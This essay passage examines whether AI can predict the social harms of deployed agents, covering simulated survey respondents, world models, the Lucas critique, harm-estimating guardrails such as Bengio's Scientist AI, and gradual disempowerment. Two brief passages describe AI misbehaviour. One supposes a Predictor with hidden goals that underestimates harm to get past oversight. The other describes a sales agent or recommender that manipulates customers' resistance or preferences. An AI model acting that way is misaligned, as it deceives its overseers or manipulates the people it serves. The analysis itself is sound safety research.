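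*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated twins tested by the Pew Research Center estimated public opinion poorly, especially that of Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. These distortions are compatible with the low variation Peng and colleagues found, if simulated people resemble the stereotype of their group too closely.

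#### Predicting what an intervention does

The results for predicting experimental effects are more encouraging. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones, and at 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished and so couldn't have been in its training data.

A high correlation shows that the model can rank interventions, but not that it predicts the size of their effects accurately. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, the correlation would still be perfect. Peng and colleagues cite evidence that language models overestimate experimental effects. They also note that an earlier set of twins, built from the same 500 answers, reproduced only about half the effects the experiments had found in people.

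A correct ranking may be enough for a planner choosing between two leaflets, but a reviewer deciding whether a side effect is tolerable needs to know its size as well. Survey experiments also tend to record what people answer on their own shortly after reading something, whereas the harms of a new rent policy or news feed develop over months and depend on what other people do.

### Forecasts for sale

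Companies already sell simulated populations. Simile, whose technology builds on the interview study by Park and colleagues, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a $2 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reports in *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026) that Simile built 400,000 twins for the pharmacy chain CVS to help patients take their medicine more reliably. A competitor, Aaru, has worked for McDonald's and the consultancy EY. It repeated a complex EY survey in a day and closely matched the original results.

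Reproducing a finished survey is a weaker test than predicting an event, and Aaru got the 2024 US presidential election wrong. Huxiu adds that the industry has no common standard of validation. A 2025 review by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg found a similar gap in academic work on social simulations built with language models, where many studies checked only whether the simulation seemed believable. Language models are good at producing believable text whether or not it is true, so this is a poor test of them.

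Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts for 14 US Senate races with the results. Simulated surveys did worse than real polls, but not drastically. Their root-mean-square error on the margin between the two main parties was 8.3 points, against 6.4 points for averages of real polls published the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races is a small sample.

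Simulated respondents seem to do best where real polls are plentiful. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, another Verasight report, Morris, Leff and Enns found that simulated answers came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. A planner that previews an unfamiliar policy this way would be asking the second kind of question.

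Other commercial tests check simulated answers only against human answers. In a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, simulated shoppers reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys on personal-care products. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the human answers were also hypothetical and that nobody checked what people later bought. Researchers at Prolific, another company that surveys real people, compared simulated answers with those of 996 Americans. They recommend using such simulations to explore which way opinion might go, but not to measure it, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

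Recht (2026) argues in *Frontiers in Making up People* that a poll measuring opinion has to reach real people, whereas someone forecasting an election can use any model that works. By that standard, a preview is a forecast, and nobody should reject it merely because its people are simulated. But its track record has to consist of forecasts made before the event, which for these harms means forecasts of what would change after a policy began. CVS, for instance, could record how much its simulated patients' habits improve after a reminder and compare this with real prescription refills.

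### Beliefs and intentions in the state

Simulated surveys produce opinions, but a robot in someone's kitchen has to track what that person currently believes. In an example from *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026), someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she is looking away. A model that tracks only objects predicts that she will go to the cabinet, while one that also tracks her beliefs predicts that she will look where she left the mug.

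Fei and Zhao therefore divide the state into a physical part $s^{\text{phy}}$ and a mental part $s^{\text{ment}}$, which includes beliefs, goals, feelings, relationships and social norms. They divide an action in the same way, into what a person physically does and what they mean by it. The prediction becomes

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = p(s'^{\,\text{phy}} \mid s^{\text{phy}}, s^{\text{ment}}, a^{\text{phy}}) \; p(s'^{\,\text{ment}} \mid s^{\text{phy}}, s^{\text{ment}}, a^{\text{phy}}, a^{\text{ment}})$$

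The intended meaning appears only in the second factor, because an intention to comfort someone has no physical effect until it becomes a word or a gesture. A model with this state can represent some harms that no video shows. If a robot puts a misplaced medicine bottle back where it belongs without telling the owner, the room looks tidier, but the owner may no longer know where the medicine is.

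Fei and Zhao tested the idea by having eight language models predict which of six actions a person in a short story, a series of pictures or a video would take. With the full method, the models first wrote down the physical and mental state, worked out what the person could know, and simulated the result of every action. All eight did best with this method. Leaving out the mental part made their predictions worse, especially in scenes between people.

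The researchers also replaced individual steps with correct answers written by people, to see which step caused the remaining errors. Most came from predicting how an action changes the situation. A preview depends on that step, which here covered a single action among a few people. Changes in what a whole street considers normal involve far more people and take months.

*Imagine, Don't Narrate*, by Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama, compares two kinds of model for predicting how trust and resistance change during a conversation, using an artificial test in which the true values are known. Three small language models wrote out possible continuations in words. They had learned how trust and resistance develop, but 89% to 100% of this information was lost from their text by the fifth step. A model that predicted trust and resistance directly, without any text, was 2.8 to 3.9 times as accurate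 and more than a thousand times as fast.

The language models in this test were tiny by current standards, so larger ones may lose less. The result still complicates the case for written forecasts, which are easy for a reviewer to read but may contain much less than the model has learned. A graph of predicted trust might be a good compromise if the hidden quantity corresponds to trust. Platnick and colleagues could check this because they had built the test, but nobody can look up a real customer's true level of trust.

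Including trust as a variable in the world model's state also lets a planner target it. Platnick and colleagues want agents that can steer a conversation as it happens. A sales agent that predicts a customer's resistance could use the prediction to stop pushing or to get around the resistance. Similarly, a recommender that predicts preferences can gain by changing them.

### The Lucas critique

Many economic forecasts rely on records of people's past behaviour, and language models learn from text about that behaviour. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that forecasts of a new policy's effects can fail even when the records they are based on are accurate. People choose their behaviour partly in response to the policy in force, so a new policy can change the relationship the model has learned. The problem is closely related to performative prediction, where the forecast itself causes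 the change.

Suppose a government suspends its sales tax on washing machines for one week every August. Shops normally sell 1,000 a week, but in that week they sell 3,000. A model trained on these records predicts sales of 3,000 a week if the government abolishes the tax permanently. But 1,800 of the 2,000 extra buyers had only waited for the tax-free week or bought a little early. Once every week is tax-free, nobody has a reason to wait or buy early, and sales settle at about 1,200.

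The standard reply is to model what people want and what limits them, and to work out their behaviour from that. A household needs a new machine when the old one breaks, prefers to pay less, and can manage without one for a few weeks. None of this changes with the tax. Simulated households with these goals would concentrate their purchases in the tax-free week under the old policy and spread them out under the new one.

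Zheng and colleagues took this approach and concluded that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". Their experiments partly support this conclusion. An analyst using the simulated tax records would have estimated the elasticity of income (the percentage change in income when people keep 1% more of each extra coin) at about 0.87, but the Saez formula worked best with a value of about 3. Past data alone would therefore have led to a worse tax, largely because the workers' reactions affected one another.

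However, Zheng and colleagues chose the workers' goals themselves, so the experiment can't show that real people's goals stay the same. The workers can also adapt only through the actions the simulation gives them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about the AI Economist's welfare results, which hold only if people don't respond in ways the simulation omits. If a real tax rise made builders emigrate, for example, the model would be wrong even if its workers had learned to trade wood well.

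Language models might fill this gap, because they can suggest responses that no programmer listed. Karten and colleagues argue that elections reduce the problem because the rules in their simulation change along with the economy, but that doesn't make the simulated voters any more like real ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models have learned people's goals or only their past answers. Hewitt and colleagues' success with unpublished experiments suggests that the models do more than reproduce known results. Peng and colleagues found evidence against this when they tested digital twins for the default effect, people's tendency to keep an option already selected for them. The twins showed the effect strongly in a famous published experiment but not in a newly designed one, so they seem to have reproduced a known result without the human tendency behind it.

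When digital twins do pursue goals, they may do so more rationally than real people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that they behaved less like human decision-makers than like "Homo economicus", the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks. A simulated tenant of this kind would compare every flat in the city before accepting a rent increase, so a simulation might underestimate how much pricing software costs real tenants. The same study found that telling twins about current events hardly improved their predictions, so they may also be poor at forecasting how people will react to new circumstances.

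A direct test would give simulated people a policy that can't be in the model's training data, record the forecast, and later compare it with the real outcome. The field experiments on social media feeds would have been a good opportunity. If a simulation had predicted a small fall in polarization and no change in well-being before Stray and colleagues published those results, its forecast for the next feed-ranking algorithm would deserve some trust.

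### Reading a simulated society

A film of a simulated city would be nearly useless to a reviewer, because it could show only a few of the million residents, in one of many possible futures. The reviewer needs figures for the whole population from many runs. Suppose a city simulates 100 pairs of years, with and without 2,000 robotaxis, and gets these invented results:

| Indicator | Without robotaxis | With robotaxis | Pairs in which it got worse |
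|---|---|---|---|
| Average journey | 31 min | 29 min | 12 of 100 |
| Average journey, slowest tenth of travellers | 64 min | 71 min | 88 of 100 |
| Bus routes in service | 40 | 37 | 64 of 100 |
| Residents who made no journey in a typical week | 5.0% | 5.6% | 71 of 100 |

An official who saw only the first row would probably approve the robotaxis. Some of the harm even improves the figure in that row. The average covers only journeys that take place, so it falls if people with slow journeys give up and stay at home.

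The last column is also easy to misread. A result that appears in 88 of 100 pairs isn't 88% certain, because every run uses the same simulated residents. If they are fonder of new technology than real residents are, all 100 pairs contain the same error. The city could repeat the exercise with different language models and with personas from different sources, and show the official where the results differ.

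The choice of rows also depends on the values of whoever chooses them. In the AI Economist, the Saez tax always beat a simplified version of the US federal tax on one measure of welfare, but the US tax often won on equality multiplied by productivity. The simulated workers were equally well modelled in both comparisons. The welfare measure weights workers in inverse proportion to their income, so a gain in well-being for someone earning 20 coins counts five times as much as the same gain for someone earning 100. Many people would defend that weighting and others would reject it, but a reviewer who sees only "welfare up 8%" won't know that the figure depends on it.

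In the robotaxi example, the slowest tenth of travellers lose seven minutes on average, the other nine tenths save three, and some residents stop going out. A better simulation could make these figures more accurate, but the official would still have to judge how many saved minutes would justify closing a bus route. The people who depend on that route should therefore have a say in which indicators the city reports.

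## Guardrails that estimate the probability of harm

A simulated city gives an official a table of indicators to weigh. A more ambitious proposal replaces the table with a single number, the probability of a specified harm. Before an agent acts, a guardrail uses a model to estimate this probability and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit.

Guardrails that estimate probability let a developer ask about any harm that can be described in a sentence, over any time horizon. For the delivery robot, that might be "If the robot stops by this door every morning, someone on this street will give up going to the corner shop within a year." A model can estimate the probability of that without simulating a year of mornings second by second, and no reviewer has to notice a narrow gap in a video. SafePred, the guardrail for computer-using agents, also works with written predictions, but its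 score measures how serious a policy breach is. People can check probabilities against outcomes, because about one in ten of the statements rated at 10% should come true.

### A committee of theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out what such a guardrail could guarantee. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the evidence. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' risk estimates can hide a correct warning from a minority. Acting on the highest estimate is safer, but then one member with an implausible theory could veto everything, so the committee should consider only theories that are plausible enough.

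Bayes' rule supplies the plausibility. After observations $D$, the weight of a theory $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)$$

where $P(\tau)$ is its weight beforehand and $P_\tau(D)$ is the probability it gave to what then happened. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Call the set of kept theories $K_\alpha$. The bound is then

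$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in K_\alpha} P(H \mid x, \tau, D)$$

Here $H$ is the harm, $x$ is the situation together with the proposed action, and $\tau^*$ is the true theory. In words, the real risk is at most the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible. Bengio and colleagues proved that this holds for every action at every time, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$.

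Suppose an agent that plans bus services proposes closing a stop, and the harm is that a resident becomes housebound. Three theories have weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the risk under each is 0%, 2% and 40% respectively. The weighted average is 2.5%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guardrail drops the third theory and gets 2%, which is less cautious than the average. With $\alpha = 0.04$, it keeps all three and gets 40%. If the limit is 5%, the guardrail allows the closure with $\alpha = 0.1$ and blocks it with $\alpha = 0.04$.

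The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list from the start, with a weight above zero. If every theory on the list leaves out how residents without a car get around, the bound can be wrong no matter how much data arrives. The guardrail must also calculate the weights correctly, but doing this exactly usually takes far too much computation.

A strong guarantee also makes the guardrail very cautious. Bengio and colleagues used 1,024 theories with equal starting weights in an experiment with a simple game. A 95% guarantee then requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.00005, so a theory can block an action even with a tiny share of the weight.

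The agent in the game chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds and earned a random reward each time, but the game exploded if a reward was too high. This setup imitates cases in which a user's profit conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small $\alpha$ rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average, so the cautious bound had no clear advantage in this test.

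### Scientist AI and its status in 2026

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has since built a larger project on this idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. It could check each of another AI agent's proposed actions, and block or replace any that exceeds a limit on harm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build this system, with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that other companies can attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

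LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which a user enters the statement that certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The central component, the Predictor, puts the probability that this is true at 55%. Before releasing that figure, the system estimates the chance that releasing it will cause a harm on the designers' list and compares this with a baseline estimate, the chance of the same harm if it gives no answer. If the first estimate is 30%, the system withholds the answer.

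In the safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that acts on hidden goals. To do serious damage, such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers, and training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. They prove a bound on the probability of this under stated conditions.

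The proof doesn't cover errors caused by too little data, or show that the data is good enough to reveal the relevant dangers. These are the main worries for delayed and social harms. The design is also unfinished. It requires software that separates facts from claims in the training data, but the paper specifies only what that software must achieve. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

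### Can anyone specify and model social harm?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader programme, to which the committee of theories belongs. A guaranteed safe system needs three parts:

- a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings
- a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

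The world model should cover every possible future effect that matters to the specification. For a machine that makes DNA, the specification could forbid sequences useful for producing pathogens, and the world model would describe how molecules cause disease. For an agent that screens job applicants, it is much harder to say what the specification or the world model should contain.

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough specification. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call "harm" a vague term with disputed borderline cases. They add that a measurable substitute may track harm well until a system starts optimising for it. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of such a concept must be incomplete.

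Critics raise similar doubts about the world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the programme to the models engineers use to test bridges, and notes that the programme aims to go far beyond them. In a discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a sceptic asks how anyone could produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model broad enough to include everything people might do.

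Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. If the model has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for $n$ steps is actually safe with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This is a fair answer, but the guarantee becomes weak over long periods. With one step per day and $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, the guaranteed probability of safety is 69% after a year and less than 3% after ten.

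One proposal for handling human behaviour is to list everything each person might do and prove the plan safe in every case. For a robotaxi service, the list would have to include all bus passengers switching to robotaxis at once. The verifier would then reject the service unless someone had evidence to rule out that case.

They also argue that an accurate world model must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out complicated, dangerous plans. This argument works well for a deliberate takeover. But a town can lose its bus routes without anyone planning or predicting it, so the fact that such harms happen doesn't show that a model could foresee them.

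Dalrymple and colleagues' most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can dispute them. The researchers accept that models of society will be less rigorous than models of sensors, and suggest approving systems for a limited period, after which the systems must pass verification again. This would help with slow harms if the people who renew the approval also look for damage that has appeared in the meantime.

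### A million small risks

Even a perfect estimate of each action's risk can lead to a bad decision about all of them. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious harm. A million independent actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, all pass. The probability of at least one serious harm is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

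If every action carried the maximum allowed risk, there would be about a thousand serious harms. The game with the exploding options shows the same problem on a small scale. A guardrail that used the true theory, and so made no errors, still allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per choice. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 choices at 10% each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

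The 2026 safety case therefore has a second limit, which covers the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that checking each answer doesn't ensure that the system stays within that limit. They suggest giving each answer a fixed allowance of risk or keeping a running budget, and leave the details to future work.

A simple budget would work as follows. Each action spends its estimated probability of harm, and when the total reaches a limit $B$, the guardrail blocks further actions or refers them to a person. The probability of at least one harm can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, even if the actions aren't independent:

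$$P(\text{at least one harm}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n \le B$$

With a total risk budget of 1%, the agent could take 10,000 actions that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. To take a million actions, it would have to keep the average risk per action to one in a hundred million.

Such estimates would be hard to check. If $n$ independent actions cause no harm, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about $3/n$. Confirming a rate below one in a hundred million would take about 300 million harmless actions.

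The budget also has to cover the right period and the right group of agents. A daily budget of 0.01% adds up to 3.65% over a year. If a thousand companies each use up a budget of 1%, the expected number of serious harms is ten. A regulator would have to set a common budget and divide it among the companies.

Some diffuse harm involves hardly any risk of a serious event. An empty robotaxi that delays a bus by one second causes a small but certain loss, so a budget for that harm should be set in seconds of delay. Redefining the harm as a large total doesn't help a guardrail that checks single actions. Suppose the harm is "employment of under-25s in this city falls by 5% within three years", and its probability is already 30%. One company's decision to use an AI agent might raise that to 30.0001%. Scientist AI measures increases in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and this increase is about 0.000005,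 which would fall below almost any useful limit. As with the landlords who share pricing software, each company's effect can also be zero even when the joint effect is large.

The agent's supplier could instead ask how likely the fall in employment is if all 5,000 of its customers in the city use the product, and how likely it is if none do. Comparing the two answers can reveal more than running a million separate checks would. However, each answer is a forecast about a whole city over three years, so its usefulness depends largely on how accurate such forecasts are.

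### Forecasting next month and next decade

AI forecasts of events a few months away are now very good. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won the forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, reported in Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, down from 20 points a year earlier.

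A harm guardrail needs skills that these contests hardly test. Contestants mostly predict whether something will happen, while a guardrail has to estimate how much an action changes the chance of harm. Once the agent has acted, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

The contests also provide little evidence about how accurate forecasts of very small risks are. Accuracy is commonly measured as the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of one in a thousand has an error of 0.000001, and the error for a forecast of one in a million is even smaller. The scores are practically identical, yet over a million actions the first forecast implies a thousand harms and the second implies only one.

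There is little evidence on long-range forecasts, even those made by people. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. So some long-range skill exists, but it depends on the subject. The questions were also unusually clear, since people rarely disagree about whether a border has moved.

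A ten-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2036, when nobody will still be using the model that made it. Developers could instead train a model only on text written before 2006 and ask it about 2016. This would be a useful test if they kept out all later text. But the people writing the questions would know which changes turned out to matter, so the model wouldn't have to identify them itself.

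### Losing influence gradually

Harms to work and institutions are perhaps the hardest test for a harm guardrail. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control over their future without any AI rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. They think this is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, but more because the systems depend on people. Businesses need workers, workers spend their wages, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy.

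If AI does most of the work more cheaply, this dependence weakens. A company that insists on human decisions loses to one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Eventually, people might be unable to influence what happens to them or even secure basic necessities.

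Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder version, in which people remain prosperous but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's income rises from 60 to 120. Their income has doubled, but their share has fallen from 60% to 12%. A guardrail that checks for falling incomes detects no harm, while one that checks for a falling share detects a large harm. Some people would gladly accept this outcome, so a designer who chooses between the two measures is making a contested value judgment.

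The argument has weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Labour's share of income has also stayed stable through earlier waves of automation, and voters could tax AI profits and distribute the money while they still have power. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to others, whereas AI may compete in nearly all of them. They also expect companies to resist redistribution. These mechanisms are plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't show how fast the mechanisms would work or how strong they would be compared with the political reaction.

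The lack of a precedent is a deeper problem for a guardrail than the vague wording. Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody has seen an economy that doesn't need people. A theory in which societies adapt and a theory in which people lose their influence can therefore fit the historical record equally well. A guardrail that averages the theories' estimates of harm will mostly reflect the weights its designers started with. One that uses the cautious bound will keep the pessimistic theory and may block any large step towards automation.

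There is also no obvious action to block. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process with no single agent causing it and no single event defining it. The examples of harm in the 2026 safety case include one actor gaining more than a set amount of economic or political power. A guardrail could estimate the probability of that, but people could also lose influence to thousands of companies and AI systems, none of which gains that much.

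### When studies disagree about what happened

Young people's jobs are a smaller test case, and data on them already exists, but studies published in 2026 have reached different conclusions about whether AI has done any harm.

- United States: Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), at Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their title nevertheless begins "No Widespread Displacement".
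- France: the Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in the total number employed.
- Canada: Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in November 2026. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

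All three could be right, because they cover different countries and measure different things. Employers may stop hiring before their workforce shrinks, and a weak economy can hurt young applicants everywhere. But suppose a model in 2022 had assigned a 70% probability to AI reducing young people's employment by 2026. Its squared error is 0.09 if AI did reduce it and 0.49 if it did not, so a developer will reward the model if they rely on the American study and penalise it if they rely on the Canadian one.

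More precise questions solve part of this problem. If a developer names the country, the age group, the statistic and the date, everyone can agree on the score. But the statistic doesn't show why hiring fell. Suppose hiring of young people falls by 10% in exposed jobs and by 8% in the others. AI may have caused the difference of two percentage points. It may have caused more if it also reduced hiring in the other jobs, or nothing if exposed industries were shrinking for other reasons. More years of the same statistics might not show which explanation is right.

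Scientist AI has a sensible way of recording such disputes. Its training data would state that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a gap and that Statistics Canada reported no broad effect, leaving the Predictor to estimate what is true. The Predictor could then give an honest estimate of 55%, but the developer still couldn't tell whether 55% was a better estimate than 20%.

A model trained directly on published conclusions might learn to predict what researchers will conclude rather than whether harm will occur. Bengio and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. Both theories fit the data equally well when the records are correct, but the second fits better when a record is wrong. If official statistics missed young people who had given up looking for work, a guardrail trained on those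 statistics could also ignore these people and still score very well.

Experiments would provide better data for training and checking guardrails. A company with 200 offices could introduce an AI agent in 100 of them, chosen at random, and compare how many young people each group hires over the next two years. If the company recorded the guardrail's forecast of the difference beforehand, it could check how well the guardrail predicted the agent's effect, separate from the general trend. The comparison would still leave out young people whom a rival stops hiring because it can't match the company's lower costs.
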